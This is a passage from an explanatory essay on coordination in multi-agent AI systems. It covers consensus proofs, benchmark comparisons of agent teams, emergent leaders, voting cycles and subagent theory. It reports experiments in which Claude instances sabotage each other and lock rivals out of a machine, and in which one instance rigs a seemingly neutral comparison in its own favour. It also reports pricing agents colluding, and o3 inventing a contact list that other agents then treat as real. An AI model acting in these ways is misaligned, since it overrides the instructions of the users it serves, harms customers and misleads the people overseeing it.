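Agents often have no such protocol and must judge whom to trust. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test in which an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scouts. The agent is not told that one scout lies at a fixed rate, but the reports overlap, so contradictions can expose the liar. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

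Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that processes can fail to reach agreement even when none of them sends false information. In their model, the processes need to agree on a single bit, 0 or 1, and at most one of them may crash. Every message to a working process eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it takes or on how slowly a process may run. Under these conditions, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the working processes will ever decide.

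The proof builds on the difficulty with the lease. A protocol that waits for every process will wait forever if one has crashed, so a protocol must be able to decide even if any one process doesn't respond. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that some starting positions leave the outcome open, and that from any open position an unlucky pattern of delays can lead to another open position. If such delays continue, the processes keep exchanging messages and never reach a decision.

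Real systems routinely reach agreement because they relax one of the assumptions. Some protocols make random choices, so it is vanishingly unlikely that they never reach a decision. Raft depends on timing to make progress, but not for safety. In the worst case, it could go through term after term without electing a leader, but it would never elect two in the same term.

Timeouts are harder to set for agents than for servers, because a healthy server answers in milliseconds, whereas a healthy agent may spend half an hour on a single tool call. The scaffolding could send regular messages on the agent's behalf, but those would show only that the program is running, and the agent inside it might be repeating the same useless step.

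### Measured comparisons of agent teams

None of these results shows whether language-model agents work better with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers a program merely joined together, workers under an orchestrator, peers that debated until they reached a consensus, and a hybrid with an orchestrator and messages between peers.

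All the arrangements had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the agents in a team had to share a budget that a single agent could use alone. The table shows results for five of the benchmarks, including how much each team's score differed from the single agent's, relative to the single agent's score.

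| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and workers | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning game (PlanCraft) | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The task mattered far more than the choice between an orchestrator and peers. Across all six benchmarks, agents with an orchestrator succeeded 46.3% of the time, peers 47.7% and a single agent 46.6%. Only independent agents did clearly worse, at 37.0%.

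Individual runs help explain the pattern. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the other two wasted tokens. Financial questions are easier to divide, because one agent can read filings while another reads the news.

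Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. They suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold held in 94% of cases on the two benchmarks for software repair and command-line work, but the corresponding term in the statistical model is only suggestive after corrections for multiple comparisons and for the small number of benchmarks. The language models tested, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the strongest, and a stronger single agent might leave teams less room to improve.

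They report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, with a single agent at 1. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the record of each run, how much extra work failures between agents cause. The teams' actual failure rates are only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. They could not be seventeen times as high, because a single agent already fails more than half the time. Once the analysis accounts for other features of the teams, error amplification has no significant effect on success.

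*Biological Motifs* offers a simple explanation of why a checking hub should help.

 The paper, in full *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), supposes that $n$ workers each do a separate part of a job, that each is wrong with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that one surviving error spoils the result. With no checking, the job fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np ,$$

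so a team fails at most $n$ times as often as one worker. If a hub catches each error with probability $d$, replacing $p$ with $p(1-d)$ lowers the limit to $n(1-d)$. Three workers who are each wrong 10% of the time spoil 27% of jobs without a hub, and about 7% with a hub that catches three errors in four. The paper sets its argument beside the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but they can't be the same quantity. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents, for which this model allows an amplification of no more than 4.

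Kim and colleagues' counts of different kinds of mistake give more direct evidence for checking. Agents working independently left out facts they had already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% among peers and 8.3% under an orchestrator. Coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were rare with an orchestrator (1.8%) or among peers (3.2%) but reached 12.4% in the hybrid, where agents had to follow two sets of arrangements at once.

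### When the orchestrator is the weak point

An orchestrator can catch other agents' errors, but it can also make its own. Zhu and colleagues built four systems for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, each with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, and classified their failures by hand. They attributed 67.7% of the failures to the orchestrator, for planning badly or choosing the wrong workers, and the rest to workers that misused their tools. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79%, in document retrieval, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. In other runs it lost track of the task, repeated itself or stopped too early.

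These shares don't show that the teams would have done better without an orchestrator, since Zhu and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with teams of peers. They also acknowledge a bias in the count. An orchestrator can often work around a worker's mistake, but doing so adds to its load. If the orchestrator then fails, they count the failure against it, even though the problem began with the worker.

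In a larger test of 679 tasks with seven workers, Zhu and colleagues kept the workers' models fixed and changed the orchestrator's. The system completed 44% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as orchestrator and only 12% with GPT-5. Setting GPT-5 to reason less cut its token use by about 69% and raised the share of correct steps from 25% to 30%. Their explanation is that long reasoning crowds the workers' reports out of the model's attention. They also modeled the orchestrator's uncertainty as an early oscillation that dies away plus a slow rise caused by the growing context. The curve fits closely, but it has six adjustable parameters and they fitted it over only six steps, so the fit is weak evidence for that account.

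A strong orchestrator may matter less than strong workers. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, teams with strong workers beat teams with strong orchestrators in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 when every agent was strong. Lu and colleagues also found that their PlanCraft teams needed an orchestrator but depended little on which model it used. Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong orchestrator does matter, at least for long tasks in which it must track many reports.

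### Larger teams without an orchestrator

Kim and colleagues found that, under a fixed budget, each agent had too little left for reasoning once a team grew beyond three or four. Anthropic tried much larger teams with a far larger budget. It gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum to coordinate. The search had no orchestrator, and nobody assigned the agents places to search. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

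The team, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents on the same model, each with its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but the two groups didn't search the same code. Anthropic had told the independent agents to concentrate on each project's core directories, and roughly half of the team's flaws lay outside them. Within the core directories, the two methods found about as many flaws per token as each other.

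The team's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search anywhere. Anthropic did not give the independent agents the same freedom, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from the benefit of coordination. Coordination did change how the team worked. Its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods shared only 12 findings, so the team missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

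Agents can search different projects for flaws independently, because missing a flaw in one doesn't affect the search in another. Building a program is harder to divide, because each part has to fit the rest. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, again with a forum and a shared code repository. Some teams received only a general instruction to form groups and cooperate. Others received a list of groups to form, such as programmers and play testers. In a third version, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

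The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling interfaces. This result is weak evidence about leadership, because Anthropic doesn't report how far the other agents obeyed the chief executive. Anthropic attributes the bad games to the models' poor taste in games, so even a leader that everyone obeyed might have produced a bad one.

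The choice of model made more difference to how the agents worked together. In teams of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both merged often and truly shared code. Training may improve such habits. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) introduces a series on training small models to work in swarms. Its first example takes about five hours and costs roughly $50.

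Peers can also fail because no agent has all the facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, while the facts that only one agent had favoured the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An orchestrator that collected every fact might do as well, but the workers would have to recognise which facts were worth reporting.

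### A leader that nobody appointed

A group of agents can end up with a leader even when its design doesn't include one. Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs put 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, into the game Minecraft for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. According to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, an Argentine news report, the researchers assigned no offices or system of government. The agents had a directory of names and a shared space for documents.

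Ada was the first name in the directory, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to her. She became the colony's coordinator without any discussion or vote. She wrote a plan for the settlement, and others began asking her permission before they acted. After the third night, she told the agents to stop distant digging and exploration and wait in lit shelters. This protected them from monsters, but with much of the colony indoors, food began to run short.

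The agents most likely chose the same agent to write to because they were copies of one model reading the same list. Similarly, in an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In Minecraft, this shared habit picked a leader, as an election would, but it provided no way to replace that leader, as Raft does. Nobody tested whether the agents would have turned to the second name on the list if Ada had been removed.

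A coordinator didn't make the colony efficient. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes four agents that spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

The same researchers also set GPT agents against Claude agents in Mindustry, a strategy game, and the GPT side won six of seven games. They described the GPT agents as more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions democratically. According to Tom's Hardware, the hive was the basis of the more successful strategy, but the two sides also ran on different models, so we can't tell from the score which difference decided the games.

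## Competition between the parts, and when they amount to one agent

The agents in Minecraft ended up with a leader because nearly all of them wrote to the same name. A group can also settle on one action without a leader, if its parts compete and the strongest wins. Researchers have used this idea since the 1950s, partly to avoid a regress. A theory in which a supervisor inside the mind chooses between its parts still has to explain how the supervisor chooses.

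### Selection by competition

Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium (1959) is a design for a program that recognises patterns such as letters or Morse code. Its parts are called demons, some of which each detect one feature, such as a vertical line or a closed loop. The level above has one demon for each letter, which "shouts" by producing a number that rises with the number of its letter's features in the image. An R sets off the demon for R and, less strongly, the demon for P. A decision demon then picks the loudest.

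So Pandemonium has competition and a selector as well. Without the decision demon it would give no answer, but this demon only finds the largest of the numbers that the demons below it produce.

The parts can also find the largest number among themselves. Suppose part $i$ has strength $x_i$, and each part weakens all the others in proportion to its own strength. In every round,

$$x_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; x_i - \varepsilon \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\Big).$$

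With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and strengths of 5, 4 and 3, one round leaves 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2. The weakest part reaches zero in the second round and the middle one in the fifth, leaving only the strongest to act. Two parts that start exactly equal would shrink together, and neither would win. A real system therefore needs some randomness to break ties, much as Raft's servers do when two candidates split the vote.

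Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind made of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. In a child playing with blocks, a process called Builder adds to the tower and another called Wrecker knocks it down. Both belong to Play, which competes with processes such as Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict for long, Play weakens against its rivals, and the child may go off to find food. Both processes then lose their chance to act, without anything having to judge between them. Minsky's society has many small managers like Play but no selector at the top.

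Rodney Brooks designed a robot control system in 1986 with three layers. The lowest keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places. Each layer runs from sensors to motors by itself, and a higher layer can briefly override signals in a lower one. If the top layer fails, the robot still wanders without hitting anything. Brooks fixed the layers' priorities in the wiring, so no running process chooses between them.

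One of the robots from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started the arm reaching when they stopped turning. The two parts coordinated through the robot's position, as the five code reviewers coordinated through their board.

In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, many specialised processes in the brain work at once, outside consciousness. They compete for access to a shared workspace that holds only one content at a time. When one process wins, the workspace broadcasts its content to all the others, which can respond to it, and the next competition begins. Somebody who hears her own name across a noisy room, for example, can at once turn her head, remember the voice and think of a reply.

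Versions of the theory differ on whether a separate component selects the post. In Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux's version, groups of neurons suppress each other until one prevails, roughly as in the formula above. Stan Franklin's IDA, a program that assigned US Navy sailors to new jobs, was based on the theory and had a component that picked the winner.

### Whether a mind needs a central place

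A workspace that receives the winning content may look like a centre. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that the brain has no "Cartesian Theatre", his term for a place where everything a person experiences comes together.

One of Dennett's arguments uses an illusion. A red spot flashes on a screen, and a moment later a green spot flashes to one side of it. People report a single spot that moves across and turns green on the way, but the brain has no information about the green spot until it flashes. Perhaps the brain delays the experience until the second flash has arrived, and then fills in the movement. Or perhaps the person experiences two separate flashes, and the brain immediately replaces that memory with one of a moving spot. The person would give the same report either way, and Dennett argued that no recording of the brain could show which account is right. The accounts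 differ only if there is an exact moment when a content enters the theatre, and he concluded that neither the moment nor the theatre exists.

An obvious objection is that something may be true even if nobody could detect it. Baars instead replied that a theatre needs no inner spectator. In his theory, the audience is the many specialised processes that receive the broadcast.

A third reply is that someone can half-notice many things at once but can't walk left and right at the same time. Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney argued in 1999 that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a central selector of actions, partly because a central selector needs less wiring when many actions compete. Seven competitors that all suppress each other need 42 one-way connections, and an eighth adds 14 more. With a central selector, each new competitor adds only two.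 Dennett's argument doesn't rule this out, because the place that selects actions need not be a place where experience comes together.

### A majority that goes round in circles

These theories explain how competing parts can produce an action, but not when the parts amount to one agent. A common test counts the parts as one agent if a single consistent ranking of the options could have produced the system's choices. Because the test uses only those choices, rivals can pass it without any controlling process, and a team with an orchestrator will fail it if the orchestrator keeps reversing its decisions.

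Suppose three subagents vote on a faulty module. The team can patch it (A), rewrite it (B) or remove it (C).

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If subagent 1 ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, subagent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and subagent 3 ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each subagent's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

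If the team starts with plan A and each change of plan uses 1,000 tokens, a majority will vote to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A. The team is then back at plan A and has used 3,000 tokens. Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump.

If there is time for only two votes, their order decides the result. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If the first vote is B against C, A wins in the end, and if it is C against A, B does. An agent that sets the order could therefore bring about any of the three plans without having a vote.

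If three voters are each equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, a cycle appears in only 12 of 216 cases, or about 5.6%. Agents with the same weights would presumably agree more often than voters with random rankings, unless their instructions gave them different priorities.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose a rule for ranking three or more options always produces a consistent group ranking, whatever the members' rankings are. Suppose it also ranks one option above another whenever every member does, and ranks each pair of options using only how the members rank that pair. Then one member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's. A group that wants to avoid a dictator has to give up one of the other conditions.

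### Harsanyi's theorem

One way to avoid this problem is to count how strongly members prefer an option, which rankings leave out. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows the consequences of doing this for lotteries, which are choices that yield each option with a known probability. The theorem has three premises.

1. Each member's preferences between lotteries meet the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The member can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons never form a cycle. If the member prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same third lottery into both doesn't reverse the preference. And no outcome is so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
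2. The group's preferences meet the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Whoever meets the axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$. Harsanyi's conclusion is that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members',

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i + c .$$

The three premises allow some weights to be zero or negative. To make every weight positive, we need a stronger version of the third premise, in which the group prefers a lottery whenever at least one member prefers it and none prefers the alternative.

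If each of the three subagents assigns a utility of 2 to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third, and the weights are equal, all three plans score 3. The group is then indifferent between the plans instead of cycling through them. If subagent 1 instead values the patch at 4, plan A scores 5 and wins.

The theorem's second premise assumes that the group has a utility function, rather than deriving this from the rationality of its members. Majority voting violates that premise. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, and even a sum that gives one member all the weight satisfies the three premises.

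### A committee whose members can all say no

A group can violate the second premise and still be impossible to exploit. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that moves from $x$ to $y$ only if no member objects, so $u_i(y) \geq u_i(x)$ for every member $i$, and at least one member is better off.

In his pizza example, one member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee will add either topping to a plain pizza, but it will never swap one topping for the other. It has incomplete preferences, which means it ranks neither option above the other and keeps whichever it has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would accept a free swap in either direction.

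No series of offers can bring such a committee back to where it started minus a fee, because every change it accepts leaves all the members at least as well off. If the three subagents had vetoes instead of votes, they would never waste tokens going from A to C to B, because each of those changes is worse for one of them, but they would also never leave the plan they began with.

Wentworth also argued the converse, that any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options match those of some committee whose members each have a veto. The order dimension is the smallest number of members such a committee needs, and for the pizza it is two. His leading example was a financial market. What a market will buy depends on how wealth is divided among its traders, which depends on past trades. The traders never decide together to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference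 between one division and another. A market can be very hard to exploit even though it has no utility function.

One reader objected that people who believe in subagents mean something stronger than incomplete preferences. A system may act like a committee without having members. Wentworth agreed that how a system behaves and how it is built are separate questions. He conjectured that such behaviour would rarely evolve in a system without real subagents, because most changes to such a system would create wasteful cycles. Nobody had tested this conjecture. Someone investigating a system of AI agents therefore can't tell from its choices alone how many parts made them.

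Four years later, Wentworth withdrew the central claim because Nate Soares had convinced him that a committee could do better by making contracts. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* recounts part of their argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) returns to the pizza example. John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

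| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. A contract can remove both vetoes. Suppose that on 50 evenings they have mushroom and can get anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and can get pepperoni. Without a contract, they keep what they have every evening. If a contract lets them make both switches, they eat anchovy 50 times and pepperoni 50 times, which raises John's total from 150 to 200 and David's from 200 to 250.

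If the offers were unequal, say 20 evenings of the first kind and 80 of the second, the same contract would hurt David, whose total would fall from 260 to 220. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract partly random. If David gives up his veto with probability one quarter, they can expect to eat anchovy on 80 evenings, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 20, which raises both totals by 20.

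They call preferences strongly incomplete if the committee prefers one option to another but can't compare either one with a third, as with anchovy here. They argue that a contract can always improve matters for everyone in that case, and that in every other case the preferences already fit a utility function. Committees that can make contracts should therefore tend to become single utility maximisers. By this definition, the three deadlocked subagents already count as one agent, because they agree on no comparisons and so their behaviour fits a utility function that gives all three plans the same value.

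Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a sketch and list several gaps. John and David must expect the same offers, or they may not agree on the probabilities. The sketch also has them plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Finally, real contracts take resources to write and enforce.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a deeper objection in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. He had a stake in the answer because he had proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. He argued that a veto on every step is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. An agent that foresees a chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni can accept the anchovy first and end up with pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, without forming a new preference. Wentworth replied that agents seldom know which trades will come. Thornley answered that they don't need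 to, because an agent can treat accepting the anchovy as a gamble on the later offer.

Petersen (2023) proved a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His rule has the agent compare whole plans instead of single trades. The agent may choose any acceptable plan that was not strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule avoids foreseeable losses and missed gains, even under uncertainty, and some of its preferences stay incomplete no matter how many choices it makes.

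These replies suit a single agent that carries out its own plan, but separate members can abandon a shared plan partway through. Once the pizza has anchovy on it, David has his favourite of the three and can veto the pepperoni. John can foresee this and refuse the anchovy. The plan works only if something holds David to it, as the contract was meant to do. Whether separate subagents merge into one agent may therefore depend on whether they can make binding promises.

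### Three instances with incompatible instructions

In the same August 2026 work as its fantasy-game experiment, Anthropic tested what happens when agents begin without any agreement. In each episode, three instances of one Claude model had four hours to port the same program to another programming language. Each had instructions to use a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

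With every model, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and became increasingly aggressive. In many episodes, one instance ended the conflict by locking the others out of the machine. In others, all but one gave up. Any other conflict that ended did so in a truce, often after the instances had recognised that their instructions conflicted. They then apologised, repaired the damage and asked for a human to decide.

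Episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. The Mythos 5 episodes were not always peaceful throughout, and in some of them one instance locked the others out before later restoring their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

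The three instances in an episode had identical weights, but different instructions were enough to make them compete. Instances of the same model can therefore work against each other even when each one behaves consistently.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 instances settled the matter by agreeing to compare how well the program ran in each language and adopt the winner. The instance working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. When Rust won, the others handed over the program. The agreement worked much like John and David's contract, since each instance gave up its power to obstruct the rest in exchange for a chance of winning. But the losers also abandoned their instructions. With real users, the people who had asked for the other two languages would not have got them, because of an agreement they had no part in.

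### Rivals that set one price

Agents can also act together when each has an incentive to compete. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. The game was a version of Bertrand competition, an economic model in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. In a single round, sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

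Repeated competition changes the incentive to undercut. Suppose five sellers pay 10 for each item, charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 100 a round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 takes every customer and earns 499 that round. If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Over five rounds, it would have earned 500 by staying at 15.

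When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still colluded, using a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

Such sellers look like a single firm to a customer, although none of them sets the price for the rest. They pass the behavioural test for being one agent, at least on price, but they are still a diffuse system, because the listings board is only a shared record and makes no decisions. Copies of one model might also arrive at similar prices independently, with the model as the common cause. An experimenter could check whether the sellers are responding to each other's listings or setting similar prices independently by changing one seller's listing and seeing whether the others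 follow. Anthropic does not report such a test.

Copies don't always cooperate, however. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do. Although the agents could talk to one another, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

### Services, markets and single agents

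Much of the debate about unity concerns AI far more capable than these models. Researchers often pictured such AI as one agent with one set of goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that it could instead be a collection of services, each built for a limited task such as translation, engineering design or developing new services. In his view, these services could together do everything people expect from a single superintelligent agent, so there would be little practical reason to build one.

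Drexler also rejected the assumption that a system of rational agents must itself act as a rational agent. There is no standard way to add up the members' utilities, and rational agents can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. He added that a user who deals with several services can ask one to criticise another's proposal, or go to a competitor. Treating the services as one agent assumes these options don't exist.

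His position conflicts with that of Wentworth and Lorell only for services that can make lasting agreements. A service that translates one text and then stops has nothing to gain from a contract about the future. In a similar argument about collusion, Drexler said that a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to suit another agent. The sellers in Anthropic's game could do both, and they colluded even after losing the means to negotiate.

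Language models have weakened another part of his case. Drexler expected that pressure to save resources would keep components narrow, and wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Today one model can translate, write code and plan, and needs only instructions to switch between these tasks. Operators may therefore ask a service to do only a few things while its model can do much more. Drexler saw no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents. He warned that services could produce agent-like behaviour by interacting, and expected people to build general agents anyway unless something actively prevented it.

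In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. They suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. For example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, and a third write code to analyse them. Common protocols let agents find one another and pass on work, and in a market they could buy skills they lack.

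The argument is partly economic. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for systems that send each task to the right one. How widely businesses adopt such systems depends on how cheaply they can connect agents. General ability might then grow gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think it might even appear without a central orchestrator.

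It might be unclear when such a system has arrived, because testing any one agent would miss it. One proposal is to monitor what groups of agents can do that no member can do alone, and to watch for stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. But those clusters might indicate only heavy traffic, for the same reasons that message counts are a poor guide to control.

So far this is a hypothesis about future networks, and the evidence from present teams is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that teams did much better than a single agent on financial analysis but little or no better on average. Single agents have also improved, which leaves less for a patchwork of agents to add. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle software tasks that take a person less than three hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, later estimated the figure for Claude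 Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Some writers expect economic pressure to push towards unitary agents instead, but their best-known arguments are about whether an AI acts on its own. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools that only answer questions. An agent can choose what data to gather, which outside resources to use and how to spend its computing time, which makes it more intelligent and more useful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, adds that laboratories are trying to make their models more agentic because customers want it. Both arguments could be correct even in a market full of small, specialised agents.

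The case for unity rests on speed and coherence. Information takes time to pass between agents, and some gets lost. An agent that holds the whole situation in one context can respond sooner and keep its actions consistent, which could be decisive in trading or war. An owner who just wants to make money may also find it easier to give one agent an open-ended goal than to assemble and supervise services.

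The strength of this pressure depends on the work. A single agent is faster and more coherent when each step depends on the one before, as in the planning game that Kim and colleagues used. A team does better when the work divides easily, as in their financial analysis task.

A company that sells an AI service could also combine the two. Drexler noted that one service could coordinate the others and present a seamless interface to the user. The user would deal with what seemed to be a single agent, though behind it there might be an orchestrator, a market or a fixed chain of programs.

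## Parts that are started, stopped and copied

A service may also replace the instances that do the work without users seeing any change. A developer who asks for a review in the morning may get her answer in the afternoon from an instance that didn't exist when she asked. How much the replacement matters depends on what the earlier instance left behind.

### What an instance leaves behind

Ending an instance doesn't change the model's weights, which the instance only reads, so the next instance starts from the same model. Whatever the instance wrote to a shared record stays until something deletes it. Other agents still have the tasks and credentials it gave them, and a long test it started in the background can keep running.

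When an agent is stopped, the main loss is context that nobody saved. An agent that has spent an hour on a bug has read files, tried repairs that failed and ruled out explanations, but it may have written down only its conclusion. If the software has kept the full transcript, a new process can recover most of the other information from it.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* how this works inside the model. As the model processes each token, it stores pairs of vectors called keys and values. A key works like an index entry, and its value holds the information filed there. To predict a later token, the model looks for relevant keys and draws on their values. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Even in Llama 3 70B, which is fairly small by current standards, a prediction made after 100 tokens draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying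 128 numbers.

The cache can hold plans as well as facts. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared before it had begun the line. If the server fails after "His hunger", a second server with the same model can process the transcript from the beginning and produce nearly the same cache, including the plan to end on "rabbit". A different model would read the same words but build its own cache, and might end on "habit" instead. If the transcript is lost too, the plan is lost with it.

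### One plan and three planners

In another invented example, the repair team has to replace an old login module, and one agent is the planner. The first planner writes three steps in a file: copy the user records, switch the website to the new module, and delete the old one. It then gives a worker a credential for the database, starts the copying program, and stops when its context is full.

The second planner reads the file, sees that the copying is finished, and has the workers switch the website. It then discovers that the company's phone app still uses the old module. It decides to postpone the deletion, but crashes before writing this down.

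The third planner finds two steps done and one to go. It orders the deletion, and the phone app stops working.

The plan outlasted all the processes that followed it because it was stored in a file. The reason for changing the plan was lost because it was only in the second planner's context.

A shared record can preserve mistakes as well as plans. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look at the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.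 The agents' persistent memory helped sustain the belief, but a fresh instance with no memory would have found the same file and might have drawn the same conclusion.

### What counts as the same AI

The three planners could count as one AI or as three. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers considers the simpler case of a person talking to a chatbot. He argues that the person is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation, not to the model or the hardware.

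Beckmann and Butlin set out Chalmers's reasons for thinking that the interlocutor is neither the model nor the hardware. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware doesn't fit either, because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. A forum post, *are llms persisting interlocutors*, repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on many machines but is still one cart that the customer can rely on.

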